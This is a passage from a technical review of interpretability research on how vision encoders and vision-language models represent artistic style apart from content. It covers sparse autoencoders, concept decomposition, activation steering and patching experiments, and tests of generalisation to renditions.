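$$MS^k = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}^k_n\, \tilde{a}^k_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}^k_n\, \tilde{a}^k_m}$$

Here $\tilde{a}^k_n$ is the activation of feature $k$ on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$ from a separate encoder. The paper describes this weighted average, but its printed formula divides by the number of image pairs, which would give a rarely active feature a score near 0. A feature that responds only to koalas gets a high score, while one that responds to both mobile phones and rulers gets a low one.

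The best of CLIP's original neurons scored 0.01 in each layer tested. With an autoencoder the same width as the layer, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, and with one 64 times as wide, it reached 1.00. Picking the best of many thousand features favors the autoencoder, since a feature active on only two near-identical photographs would score close to 1. But at equal width, about 90% of the features in the last layer scored higher than the original neurons.

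A user study compared the scores with human judgements. In each of 1,000 questions, people saw two sets of 16 images, one for each of two features, containing the images that most strongly activated that feature. They chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority of three answers agreed with the scores 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

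However, the score is biased against style features because the separate encoder, DINOv2, produces vectors that reflect content much more than style. A feature that responded to engravings of cats, guitars and ships would be useful for studying style, but it would get a low score because DINOv2 would place those images far apart. A feature for engraved guitars would score higher. The question in the user study may also have favoured shared objects, since people usually take "the same thing" to mean the same object.

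The training data also make style harder to capture, because ImageNet is mostly photographs. With 20 active features, the reconstruction captured 66.8% of the variance in CLIP's vectors, and the missing third could include fine differences in rendering.

### Steering LLaVA through CLIP's features

Pach and colleagues also tested whether the features affect a model's text output. They attached an autoencoder to CLIP's second-to-last layer inside LLaVA-1.5, set one feature to a chosen value at every image position, and passed the reconstructed vectors to the language decoder.

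In one example, the model received a white image and a request for a short love poem. As the value of a feature that responds to pencils increased, the poem took on the attributes of pencils, until it was only about pencils. Setting the features for knives or laptops to negative values made the model leave those objects out of its descriptions, although it still mentioned strawberries and a pencil holder.

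In a larger test, the researchers raised one feature at a time and had the model name what it saw in one word. They then measured the similarity in CLIP's space between that word and the images that most strongly activate the feature. With a white image as input, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, the similarity was 0.185 between an image and a random class name, and 0.283 between an image and its correct class name.

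Features in CLIP's encoder can therefore influence the answers of a model built on it. The published examples are features for things shown in an image, such as pencils, shipwrecks and rainbows. Polka dots are the closest to texture, but they are normally a pattern on an object. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) similarly describes features for blond hair, land and water backgrounds, and images that contain writing.

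### Counting style features

Neither the monosemanticity score nor these steering tests measure how many features respond to one style across many subjects. Measuring this would require a crossed image set, in which every subject appears in every style. A researcher could then divide the variation in each feature's activation into parts due to style, content and their interaction, as in the additive model for whole vectors.

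Suppose a set contains ten subjects, each in ten styles. A feature that is 1 for every engraving and 0 otherwise has all of its variation in the style part. A feature that is active only for the engraved guitar has 9% in the style part, 9% in the content part and 82% in the interaction. One could then count the features whose style part exceeds some threshold, ideally checking the result on new subjects.

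DomainNet's six domains offer a natural version of this test. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's image vectors for the whole DomainNet training set and a large collection of captioned images, to explain how CLIP handles unfamiliar combinations of domain and object. Quick doodles were the least similar to the other domains in CLIP's representations. The same features could be used for a count, though it would be less clean than one from a fully crossed set.

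### The concepts behind a style label

Limpijankit and colleagues took the most direct approach to artistic style, decomposing a model's vectors while it named the style of real works. They used three collections, each with five styles: early modern art (from the Northern Renaissance to Realism), modern art, and photographs of buildings. Each art collection had 2,500 images.

They compared two open models that differ greatly in accuracy. Chance is 20%:

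| Collection | Qwen3 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Early modern art | 71% | 39% |
| Modern art | 73% | 29% |
| Architecture | 84% | 72% |

LLaVA-1.5 mostly gave the same one or two answers. It correctly labelled 99% of the Abstract Expressionist works and 4% of the Cubist ones, which suggests it labelled nearly everything Abstract Expressionist.

To find concepts, Limpijankit and colleagues cut each image into a four-by-four grid, because a whole painting contains too much for one concept to describe. This gave 40,000 patches for each art collection. They showed the model one patch at a time, asked it to choose one of the five styles, and recorded the decoder's residual stream as the model produced the first token of its answer.

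The recorded vectors form the columns of a matrix $Z$. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation approximates it as the product of two smaller matrices:

$$U^*, V^* = \arg\min_{U,V}\ \lVert Z - UV \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert V \rVert_1 \quad \text{with } V \geq 0,\ \lVert u_k \rVert_2 \leq 1$$

Each column $u_k$ of $U$ is the direction of one concept, and each column of $V$ lists how strongly the concepts are active in one patch. The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second encourages few active concepts, much as in a sparse autoencoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method has no encoder network, so the algorithm finds the activations together with the directions. "Semi" means that only the activations must be zero or positive, while the directions can contain negative numbers.

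They settled on 128 concepts, few enough for people to inspect. A typical patch had about 29 nonzero activations, many of them tiny. Keeping only the highest tenth left two or three concepts per patch. To see what a concept represents, a person looks at the 24 patches that activate it most.

### How well the concepts predict the answer

A linear probe given only the 128 activations predicted Qwen3's answer for a patch with an accuracy of up to 0.95 in the final layer. When the probe's input showed only which concepts were above the threshold, its accuracy still reached 0.85.

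The 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds, because the probe predicted the model's own answer, right or wrong, from a vector that already reflects the word the model is about to produce. The probe reached 0.89 with only eight concepts in layer 30, which can hardly fully explain how Qwen3 distinguishes Rococo from Romanticism.

Another measurement points the same way. For each concept, Limpijankit and colleagues calculated how many styles its patches effectively covered, where 1 means a single style and 5 means an even mixture of all five:

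| Layer of Qwen3 | By correct style | By the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.47 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.12 |
| 30 | 3.48 | 2.39 |

Concepts in deeper layers correspond more closely to the model's answers, but no more closely to the correct styles. This resembles the shift in other decoders from grouping images by class to grouping them by answer letter. Some of the late concepts may therefore partly represent the answer the model is about to give, such as "Baroque", rather than anything visible in the patch.

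For LLaVA-1.5, the probe did well even in early layers, which Limpijankit and colleagues attribute to the model repeating one or two answers. A probe can therefore be highly accurate even when the model recognizes style very poorly.

### Removing a concept

Limpijankit and colleagues ran two interventions to find out whether the concepts affect the answer. One worked on the model's hidden state for individual patches. For a patch that the model had classified correctly, they took one of the three most active concepts and subtracted it:

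$$\tilde{h}_L = h_L - a_i u_i$$

Here $h_L$ is the vector at layer $L$, $a_i$ is the concept's activation and $u_i$ is its direction. The remaining layers then ran as usual, and the researchers measured how much the log-probability of each style changed. They compared each change with the effect of subtracting ten random directions of the same size.

Across all concept-style pairs, the change had a Spearman correlation of −0.714 with the probe's weight for the concept in that style. For example, removing a concept that the probe linked strongly to Baroque tended to make the answer "Baroque" less likely. The model's later layers therefore use these directions in roughly the way the probe does. But if a direction partly represents the answer the model is about to give, subtracting it would have this effect even if the direction contained little information about the picture.

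The other intervention, the blurring test, avoids that problem because it changes the image itself. Limpijankit and colleagues compared blurring the four concept patches with two controls, blurring four random patches and blurring four random patches from the rest of the picture. They averaged each control over ten trials. The second control lowered the log-probability of the correct style least in every setting. Nearly all the differences between concept patches and random patches were statistically significant.

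Part of the difference could arise because the random patches did not have to be as detailed as the concept patches, and blurring a patch of plain sky changes very little. The concept patches can also contain much of the picture's subject. In one published example, they showed a ship, blue water and birds in a picture that the model called Romantic.

### What art historians saw in the concepts

The six art historians on the team examined the 128 concepts from Qwen3. Three of them rated each concept by looking at its 24 patches and judging how well they belonged together, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (strongly similar):

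| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 14 | 21 | 33 | 43 | 17 |

The paper counts the 93 concepts (73%) rated 3 or higher as coherent, though a rating of 3 meant only "some shared elements". Sixty concepts (47%) scored 4 or 5. Agreement among raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

One historian also sorted the concepts by theme. Very few were united mainly by style. Most were united mainly by form, such as a palette, or by content, such as a kind of figure, though these usually mixed the two to some degree. The top patches for one concept all came from Rococo works, and most showed details of women. Such a concept predicts "Rococo" well, but that doesn't show whether the model relied on the brushwork or the presence of women.

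A second study tested whether the concepts were relevant to particular works. Each historian saw 50 artworks, 35 of which the model had classified correctly. They first named the style of each work, then saw three concepts without knowing which ones the model associated with the image and which were random.

| Historians' judgement | Model's top concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Not reflected in the artwork | 17% (13 of 75) | 70% |
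| Irrelevant to the style | 29% for the model's prediction, 33% for their own | 93% and 96% |

The historians therefore judged 22 of the 75 top concepts irrelevant to the style that the model had predicted. The contrast with random concepts is large, and the blind design makes it unlikely to reflect bias towards the team's own method. But a concept can be relevant to a style and still describe content. For example, a historian might reasonably judge a concept of saints and angels relevant to the Baroque, although it concerns what Baroque artists painted.

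### Concept multiplicity and content bias

The historians examined the cases in which a top concept seemed out of place. In one, the model correctly labeled Dante Gabriel Rossetti's painting *The Garland* as Romantic, but one of the top concepts consisted mostly of Gustave Doré's black-and-white illustrations for Dante's *Divine Comedy*. The same concept appeared when the model wrongly labeled Pieter Bruegel the Elder's *The Triumph of Death* as Baroque.

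Limpijankit and colleagues call this concept multiplicity. The patches of such a concept share several properties, here a medium, a period and a kind of scene, and the model may use a different one for each picture. They distinguish this from a neuron that responds to unrelated things like mobile phones and rulers.

Some of these cases may have a simpler explanation. The vectors for patches and whole images differ too much to compare directly, so the researchers also extracted 32 concepts from whole images. They matched each artwork to its most active image concept, then looked up the patch concepts that were unusually common among images with that image concept. For example, a patch concept that occurs in 60% of those images but only 15% of all images would rank high. This means a patch concept can be listed for an artwork that doesn't contain it, which the researchers acknowledge happened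 occasionally. Doré's prints might appear in the list for Rossetti's painting because of this lookup rather than because of how the model processed the picture.

Content bias is the model's tendency to rely on subjects that are common in a style but that experts don't consider typical of it. The main example is the concept of trees and forests. Nature is important in Romantic art, but the historians did not connect this concept with Romanticism when they saw it by itself. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* reports a related problem in CLIP, which often confuses artworks that share a subject but differ in style.

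The historians' disagreement doesn't show how much the forests mattered. A forest patch in a Romantic painting may also contain dark greens, soft edges and dramatic light. A patch-level concept includes all of these, so both interventions remove them together. To separate their effects, a researcher could repaint the forest in a Realist style, or replace it with a city street in the same Romantic style, and record how the probability of "Romanticism" changes in each case. Limpijankit and colleagues showed that their concepts matter for the style label, but neither of their interventions changed form or content alone.

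## Adding, removing and swapping style inside the model

A probe's score depends only on what a model's vectors contain. The University of Toronto probe identified style about 88% of the time, and it would have scored the same even if everything after the encoder ignored style.

In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, probes could identify an object's usual colour even from greyscale photographs and from pictures that showed the object in another colour. The vector for a grey banana apparently still contains some information about yellow, though a model that correctly answers "grey" has not relied on that information.

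To find out what a model uses, researchers change its vectors while it is running and check whether the answer changes.

### Adding, erasing and swapping

Steering adds a vector to the model's own. To get a vector for "engraving", a researcher takes $N$ pairs of images, each an engraving $x_i^+$ and a photograph $x_i^-$ of the same scene, and averages the differences between their vectors at layer $l$:

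$$v^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^l(x_i^+) - h^l(x_i^-)\right), \qquad h'^l = h^l + \alpha v^l$$

At strength $\alpha = 1$, the researcher adds the typical difference between an engraving and a photograph.

Erasure removes the vector's component along a direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Swapping, also known as activation patching, replaces that component with the one from another image $x'$:

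$$h'(x) = h(x) - (h(x) \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w} + (h(x') \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

*From Edges to Depth* (2026) used both formulas to study how vision transformers represent depth. It is also possible to swap the whole vector.

As an example, let the first number of a vector be 0 for cats and 2 for guitars, and the second be 1 for photographs and 3 for engravings. The average difference between engravings and photographs is then (0, 2). A photographed guitar starts at (2, 1), and the interventions change it as follows:

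| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the average difference | (2, 3) |
| Erase the style direction | (2, 0) |
| Erase it and restore the average style value | (2, 2) |
| Swap in the style component of an engraved cat | (2, 3) |
| Swap in the engraved cat's whole vector | (0, 3) |

Erasure leaves a style value of 0, which is further from an engraving's value than a photograph's is, so it is not neutral here. Adding back the average style value avoids this. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) does something similar after removing demographic information from vision-language models' vectors. Steering can also overshoot. Adding (0, 2) to an engraving's vector gives a style value of 5, which no picture in the example has.

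Swapping a component limits overshooting because the new value always comes from a real image. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) also limits overshooting, by replacing one concept with another in proportion to how strongly the original was present.

These calculations are simple because the style and content directions are perpendicular. If they overlapped, erasing style would also remove some of the content signal.

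A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so the result needs a control. *From Edges to Depth* repeated its erasure with ten random directions, and Limpijankit and colleagues also used ten when they subtracted concepts from Qwen3's vectors.

The effect of a swap also depends on its position. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied conflicts between what a picture shows and what a model expects, such as an object in an unusual colour. Swapping vectors only at the text positions changed at most 2% of answers in any of nine models. Swapping them only at the image positions kept nearly the full effect in the LLaVA family and 70% of it in Qwen2-VL. A style swap at the wrong positions could therefore make a model seem not to use style when it does.

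Information may also be spread over neighbouring layers, so that changing one layer has little effect. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) checked for this in Qwen3-VL-4B by swapping three layers at once and found the same overall pattern as when swapping one.

### Steering towards 22 styles

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared how well steering works for four categories of concept:

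- Entities are objects, such as a cat or an apple.
- Visual styles include cartoon, oil painting and Picasso.
- Emotions include happiness and disgust.
- Abstract concepts include justice and danger.

The style vectors came from OmniConsistency, a collection of 2,600 image pairs in 22 styles. Each pair has an original picture and a stylised version made with GPT-4o. People filtered the pairs to make sure that the stylised versions preserved structure, identity and layout. For entities, Deng and colleagues used pictures from before and after an editor removed an object.

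The other two categories had no such pairs. For emotions, the team subtracted pictures of contentment from pictures of other emotions, and for abstract concepts it used photographs of opposites such as peace and war. These vectors may therefore include differences in subject matter, which makes comparisons between the categories less exact.

Deng and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA-OneVision families. For each concept, they used 100 pairs and recorded the decoder's vector at the last token. They then added the concept's vector to one layer at a time, with $\alpha = 1$, and averaged the results over 5,000 test samples.

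They measured success as the share of answers in which GPT-4o found the concept clearly present, after comparing the answer with the one the model gave without steering. Semantic similarity is the cosine between text embeddings of the answer and the concept. For both measures, the "peak" is the value at the best layer. The spread is

$$\text{DUI} = 1 - G$$

where $G$ is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, calculated across layers. The spread is near 1 if steering works equally well at every layer and near 0 if it works at only one. These are the averages over the six models:

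| Category | Peak success | Spread of success | Peak similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 0.587 | 0.071 | 0.408 |
| Visual style | 0.257 | 0.338 | 0.485 |
| Emotion | 0.754 | 0.341 | 0.585 |
| Abstract concept | 0.253 | 0.429 | 0.329 |

Style vectors affect what the models write, but even at the best layer, steering with them succeeded only about a quarter of the time. In one successful example, the model had likened a portrait to 1960s fashion photography. After being steered towards Picasso, it described sharp, angular planes and the fragmented style of Cubism.

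### What the success and similarity scores measure

Style scores lower than entities on success but higher on similarity, and the prompts may explain the higher similarity. Deng and colleagues extracted style vectors with the prompt "Describe the style of the image", and their published style examples use the same prompt for testing. For entities, the prompt was "Describe the image concisely." Even without steering, a text about style is probably more similar to the name of a style than a description of a fruit bowl is to the word "fish". The results don't include similarity scores for unsteered answers, so we can't tell how much steering contributed.

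Similarity is also a poor guide to whether the answer makes sense. When Deng and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 5, similarity was highest, but success collapsed in the last layers. They suggest that such strong steering makes the model repeat itself or produce incoherent text.

The prompt asked about style, so the low success rate isn't simply due to a lack of prompting. Success could be even lower with a general prompt, because the output may not mention style, whatever the model's vectors contain. Style may also be harder to add than an object, because calling a photograph an oil painting contradicts evidence from the entire image, while mentioning a fish only requires adding one to the scene. In one example, the model described a possible fish in a glass of water.

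Because the last token's vector partly reflects the upcoming answer, a "Cubism" vector may also make the word "Cubism" more likely without changing how the model represents the picture.

The measures also don't show whether content survived. In the Picasso example, the steered answer still mentions a woman. In another example, the model first described a black-and-white outfit against a burgundy background. After being steered towards oil painting, it repeated itself and wrote only about Modernism and the medium of painting, without mentioning anything in the picture. GPT-4o could count both steered answers as successes.

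### What the difference in means guarantees

Deng and colleagues justify their choice of vector with a proof. Suppose a later part of the model detects style with a linear score $w \cdot h + b$, and that this score predicts style better than a constant guess. Let $\delta$ be the true average difference between vectors with and without the style. Then

$$w \cdot \delta > 0$$

If $w \cdot \delta$ were zero or negative, the average score for engravings would be no higher than for photographs. For the convex losses in the proof, such a score does no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption. Adding $\delta$ therefore raises every useful linear score for the style, while adding a vector in any other direction could lower some of them.

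This guarantee doesn't cover content. If the style and content directions overlap, the safest vector for changing style may still change the model's answer about the object.

Other methods may steer better. *Through the LENS* (2026) moved vectors towards the centres of clusters it had found in a model's activations. This beat difference-in-means steering in most conditions, especially at image positions. But the paper computed its difference vectors from sentences about each concept rather than paired pictures, so the comparison doesn't show that Deng and colleagues' style vectors were poor.

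As a further check, Deng and colleagues compared steering with actually showing the model a stylised picture:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{change in the target word's logit from steering}}{\text{change in the target word's logit from the stylised picture}}$$

For style, $\rho$ ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 across the models. The paper takes this as evidence that the vectors represent the concepts and are not arbitrary disturbances.

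The high values are less surprising near the end of the network, where the logit is almost a linear function of the last token's vector. Adding the average difference between the paired images there reproduces the average difference in logits almost automatically. The paper gives one value per model and category without naming the layer. A value near 1 also describes only the target word's logit, so the logits for objects could have changed in any way.

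### Is style spread over all layers?

Deng and colleagues conclude that stylistic information acts as a continuous bias throughout the network and isn't restricted to particular layers. They base this on an analysis of Gemma 3 that found the best layer for each sample. These layers were spread more evenly for style than for any other category.

The wide average spread of success for style seems to support this reading, but the results for individual models make it doubtful:

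| Model | Peak success for style | Spread of success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.562 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.291 | 0.164 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.215 | 0.253 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.200 | 0.443 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.154 | 0.523 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 0.118 | 0.488 |

The spread for style is widest in the models where steering hardly works. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.94, although six models are a small sample. Style steering works best in Qwen3-VL 32B, where the spread for style is closer to the spread for entities (0.083) than to the spread for style in either Gemma model.

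A low rate of accidental successes at every layer could produce this pattern. Suppose steering works at only one of ten layers, where it raises the success rate by 50 percentage points in a strong model and 10 in a weak one. If GPT-4o also counts 5% of answers as successes at every layer, the strong model scores 55% at one layer and 5% at the others, for a spread of 0.55. The weak model scores 15% at one layer and 5% at the others, for a spread of 0.85. Without the accidental successes, both would have a spread of 0.10.

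Under GPT-4o's instructions, if the original answer already contained the concept, the steered answer counted as a success as long as it kept the concept. In such cases, a vector with no effect would succeed at every layer. The analysis of best layers has a similar weakness, because if no layer has much effect, chance determines which one ranks highest.

Weak steering can't explain every wide spread, though, because emotions had about the same average spread as styles, with nearly three times the success. The contrast between styles and entities also depends on the measure. Both were concentrated in a few layers when measured by similarity, with a spread of 0.053 for styles and 0.024 for entities. When measured by changes in the target word's logit, the spreads were 0.965 and 0.932, which is almost uniform across layers.

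Even if steering does work across many layers, that would not show that the model stores or uses style at every layer. A vector added at layer 5 stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it, so steering could work from any layer before layer 20 even if only layer 20 used style. A better test would erase style from the input to one layer at a time, while leaving it available to the others.

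Model families also differ considerably. Deng and colleagues found similar layer patterns in the two sizes of Gemma 3 but different ones in other families. They attribute this to training and architecture, since models in a family share a vision encoder, projector design and training objectives. Steering was stronger and more concentrated in Qwen3-VL, so any general claim about style in vision-language models has to account for that difference.

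### Subtraction and the apparent compensation

Deng and colleagues also subtracted concept vectors, though they report this test only for entities. The models then named the entity much less often, particularly when the subtraction was in the deeper layers. But the entity's logit went up. The measure they used, Logit Boost, reached $10^6$ to $10^8$ in these layers:

$$\text{Logit Boost} = \frac{e^{\text{logit after intervention}}}{e^{\text{logit before intervention}}}$$

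They interpret the increase as compensation. In their view, the image encoder keeps supplying evidence of the object, and the attention layers act to retrieve what the subtraction removed.

A simpler explanation is possible because Logit Boost doesn't account for other words. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only options and have logits of 10 and 9, which gives "cat" a probability of 73%. If subtraction raises the logits to 24 and 30, the Logit Boost for "cat" is about 1.2 million, but its probability falls to 0.2%. A surge in one word's logit suggests compensation only if the logits of competing words don't rise as much.

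The explanation also refers to cross-attention, a separate route for image information in some models. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes dedicated cross-attention layers in Llama-3.2-Vision, whereas Qwen3-VL and LLaVA put image vectors into the same sequence as the text. In such models, ordinary attention could still gather the missing information from the image positions. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred compensation from interventions and that confirming it requires other methods.

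This kind of recovery would make style harder to erase. If a researcher removes "engraving" only at the last token, later layers could recover the hatching from the image tokens. The model would then still name the medium correctly, even if it depended on style throughout. Erasing style at the image tokens too, or blocking attention to them, would prevent this.

### V-SEAM

Swapping whole vectors between images is more informative when the images differ in only one respect. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) used images with a different meaning instead of adding noise. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) argue that such a swap can also change the background or the main object, so they edited only the part of the picture that the question was about.

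GPT-4o rewrote questions such as "Is the object red?" to name another colour. A segmentation program then located the object, and an image editor recoloured it. Wang and colleagues inspected the edits and discarded about 10% of them. They kept the pictures for which the model answered the original question correctly before the edit but not after.

They then ran the model on the edited picture $\tilde{z}$ while swapping in vectors from the original picture, and measured

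$$\Delta \ell = \hat{\ell}(x, \tilde{z}, y) - \ell(x, \tilde{z}, y)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the correct answer for the original picture, $\ell$ is the answer's logit without the swap and $\hat{\ell}$ is its logit with the swap. A large increase means that the swapped vectors carry information the answer depends on.

The experiments used two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, and 12,647 questions, most with two possible answers. Information about objects linked the image to the question at around layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations did so at around layers 9 to 15.

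To test individual attention heads, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. A head is "positive" if masking it makes correct answers less likely. It is "negative" if masking it makes the correct answer more likely on questions the model got wrong. They also tried rescaling, which amplifies the positive heads and weakens the negative ones. LLaVA's accuracy changed as follows:

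| Heads in LLaVA | Attributes | Objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 77.49% | 93.37% | 83.29% |
| Without ten positive heads | 75.01% | 92.27% | 79.75% |
| Without ten random heads | 77.46% | 93.24% | 83.00% |
| Without ten negative heads | 81.75% | 94.86% | 88.93% |
| With rescaling | 82.79% | 94.99% | 90.66% |

The positive heads mostly differed between attributes, objects and relations, which suggests some specialisation. But three of LLaVA's negative heads, all in the last few layers, were the same across all three categories. These heads may have more to do with how the model produces an answer than with any visual property.

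The accuracies don't show how removing the attribute heads affects questions about objects, so those heads could be specialised or just generally useful. The attributes were also the colour and material of objects, which are content. Applying the method to style would require an edit that renders the whole scene differently while preserving every object in it.

### Changing one attribute and preserving the others

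*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to measure both effects. It tested whether methods can isolate facts, such as a city's continent and language, in the language model Llama2-7B. When a method replaces Paris's continent with Tokyo's, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give its language as French.

The "Cause" score is how often the target attribute changes to the source's value. The "Iso" score, for isolation, is how often the other attributes keep their original values. The combined score is

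$$\text{Disentangle} = \frac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

A perfect method scores 1. Doing nothing scores 0.5 because it leaves every attribute intact. A swap that transfers every attribute also scores 0.5, so preservation and change need separate scores.

For style and content, take a photographed guitar as the original and an engraved cat as the source. The correct answers are:

| Component from the engraved cat | Medium | Object |
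|---|---|---|
| Style | Engraving | Guitar |
| Content | Photograph | Cat |
| Entire vector | Engraving | Cat |

The source has to differ in both style and content. If it were an engraving of the same guitar, swapping the entire vector would change the medium and keep the object, so it would look like a perfect style swap. Pairs that differ only in style are useful for finding where style affects the answer, but they can't show that a component contains only style.

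Training for the Cause score alone produced poor isolation in Llama2-7B. In one case, swapping the continent component also changed the answer about a city's time zone 62% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained for both scores, the average combined score on new examples rose from 56.5% to 60.1% across the benchmark's five categories (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations). Sparse autoencoders reached 48.6%. Swapping the entire vector reached only 40.5%, which is below 50% because swapping at one position doesn't always change the target.

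Some attributes, including country and language, remained hard to separate even with the better training. Period styles may behave the same way. If a model has learned that forests are typical of Romanticism, a swap that changes "Realist" to "Romantic" might also make the model more likely to describe a forest. Medium should be easier to isolate, since an engraving can show almost anything.

Some vision-language experiments have checked isolation less formally. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) used the weights of linear probes to steer models, for example to make them describe a pedestrian as being on the opposite side. The rest of the description stayed accurate. This check is useful but covers only what the description mentions, whereas direct questions can test any object in the picture.

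### A worked double dissociation

A double dissociation is a result in which removing A harms only function A, and removing B harms only function B. For style and content, this requires two removals and two questions about the same crossed image set. The numbers below are invented. They show accuracy on questions with four options, where chance is 25%:

| Intervention | Clean case: object | Clean case: medium | Collateral damage: object | Collateral damage: medium |
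|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Random subspace removed | 89% | 79% | 89% | 79% |
| Style subspace removed | 88% | 28% | 58% | 28% |
| Content subspace removed | 27% | 77% | 27% | 49% |

In both cases, removing the style subspace lowers accuracy on the medium from 80% to 28%, so testing only the medium would show no difference between them. Accuracy on the object falls by 2 points in the clean case and by 32 points in the other.

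The model's accuracy on objects was initially 65 points above the 25% expected by chance. Removing style eliminated 3% of that margin in the clean case and 49% in the case with collateral damage. Removing either subspace still reduces accuracy more on its corresponding question than on the other, so the subspaces are probably somewhat specialised, but their effects are not independent.

Testing the removal of both the style subspace and the content subspace is necessary because one kind of question may be easier to disrupt. If naming the medium is harder than naming the content, almost any damage might affect it first, and removing a supposed style subspace would look selective. Removing the content subspace tests for this. If style and content separate cleanly, the answers about the medium stay nearly intact, which can't be explained by those answers being easier to disrupt.

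Removing a subspace could also damage the model's ability to produce the word "engraving" without affecting how it represents the picture. A question such as "Do these two pictures use the same technique?" would help check for this, because the model can answer yes or no without naming the medium.

The closest result for CLIP is the qualitative one in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, which removed the noun or the adjective subspace from the vectors for artists' names. Saha and colleagues have better-tested subspaces, but they measured them only by retrieval and left behavioural ablation to future work. Their invertible map $Q$ could also produce a style swap:

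$$h'(x) = Q^{-1}\left[z_{\text{content}}(x),\ z_{\text{style}}(x'),\ z_{\text{residual}}(x)\right]$$

Swapping style keeps the content and residual blocks of one picture and takes the style block from another. Most of the encoders in the experiments classify objects and have no output for style, so they could be tested on only half of the questions in the table. CLIP could be tested on both halves by comparing the altered vector with captions for each object and each medium.

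## Whether the separation survives new styles, new subjects and real art

A style direction that works on one set of pictures may fail on another. How much a successful test proves depends on which pictures the researcher kept out of training. Suppose a probe for medium learns from photographed cats, photographed guitars and engraved cats. The other pictures then test different things:

| | Photograph | Engraving | Watercolour |
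|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Training | Training | New style |
| Guitar | Training | New combination | New style |
| Ship | New subject | New subject | New style and subject |

The easiest test uses new images of the three kinds in the training set, such as another engraved cat. Another test uses a new style, such as watercolour. The probe has no label for watercolour, so the researcher checks whether the probe's vectors place watercolours close together, or whether the model can still distinguish a watercolour cat from a watercolour guitar. A third test uses a new subject, such as ships. An engraved guitar tests a new combination, because the training set includes engravings and guitars but no engraved guitars.

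Success on new images is weak evidence of success on new combinations. Every guitar in the training set is a photograph, so training rewards a shortcut: the probe could label all guitars as photographs and use hatching only to classify cats. It would then score 100% on new images of the familiar combinations and 0% on engraved guitars. A new combination can therefore be harder than a new subject such as ships, which training has not linked to a particular medium, even though both parts of the combination are familiar.

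Most of the style results so far come from the easier tests. Saha and colleagues and the University of Toronto study used new photographs and new paintings, but neither tested what happens when training links a subject to one style.

### What CLIP has already seen

A picture unlike any in the probe's training data can also resemble images the encoder was trained on. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of web images, including many drawings and paintings. It may recognise a sketched cat because it separates content from style, or because its training data included many sketched cats.

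Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION-200M, a web collection of about 200 million captioned images, for renditions such as sketches, paintings and graphics. They labelled 19,000 of its images by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the collection, or about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of about 57 million images. The table gives their accuracy at naming objects, averaged over test sets from which the researchers had removed images of the wrong type:

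| Training images | Natural pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP was only 45% as accurate on renditions as when trained on a random sample. The random sample also contained ambiguous images, such as collages, but the middle row shows that adding renditions alone restores the accuracy. On most rendition test sets, the ratio stayed around 0.4 for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

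The remaining 17.8% is far above chance, so some of what CLIP learns from photographs carries over to drawings. That figure may be slightly too high, because the filter for natural pictures had a precision of 98% on validation images, which would leave about a million non-natural images in the training set.

Removing copies of the test images doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier experiment, researchers pruned LAION-200M of images very similar to the test sets, and CLIP still performed well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. These didn't closely match any test image, but the model still learned from them what drawings look like.

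These results show whether CLIP recognises content when the style changes, but not whether it recognises a style when the content changes. "Rendition" is also a broad category, so a model trained on cartoons and oil paintings might still fail on woodcuts.

### Familiar styles with unfamiliar subjects

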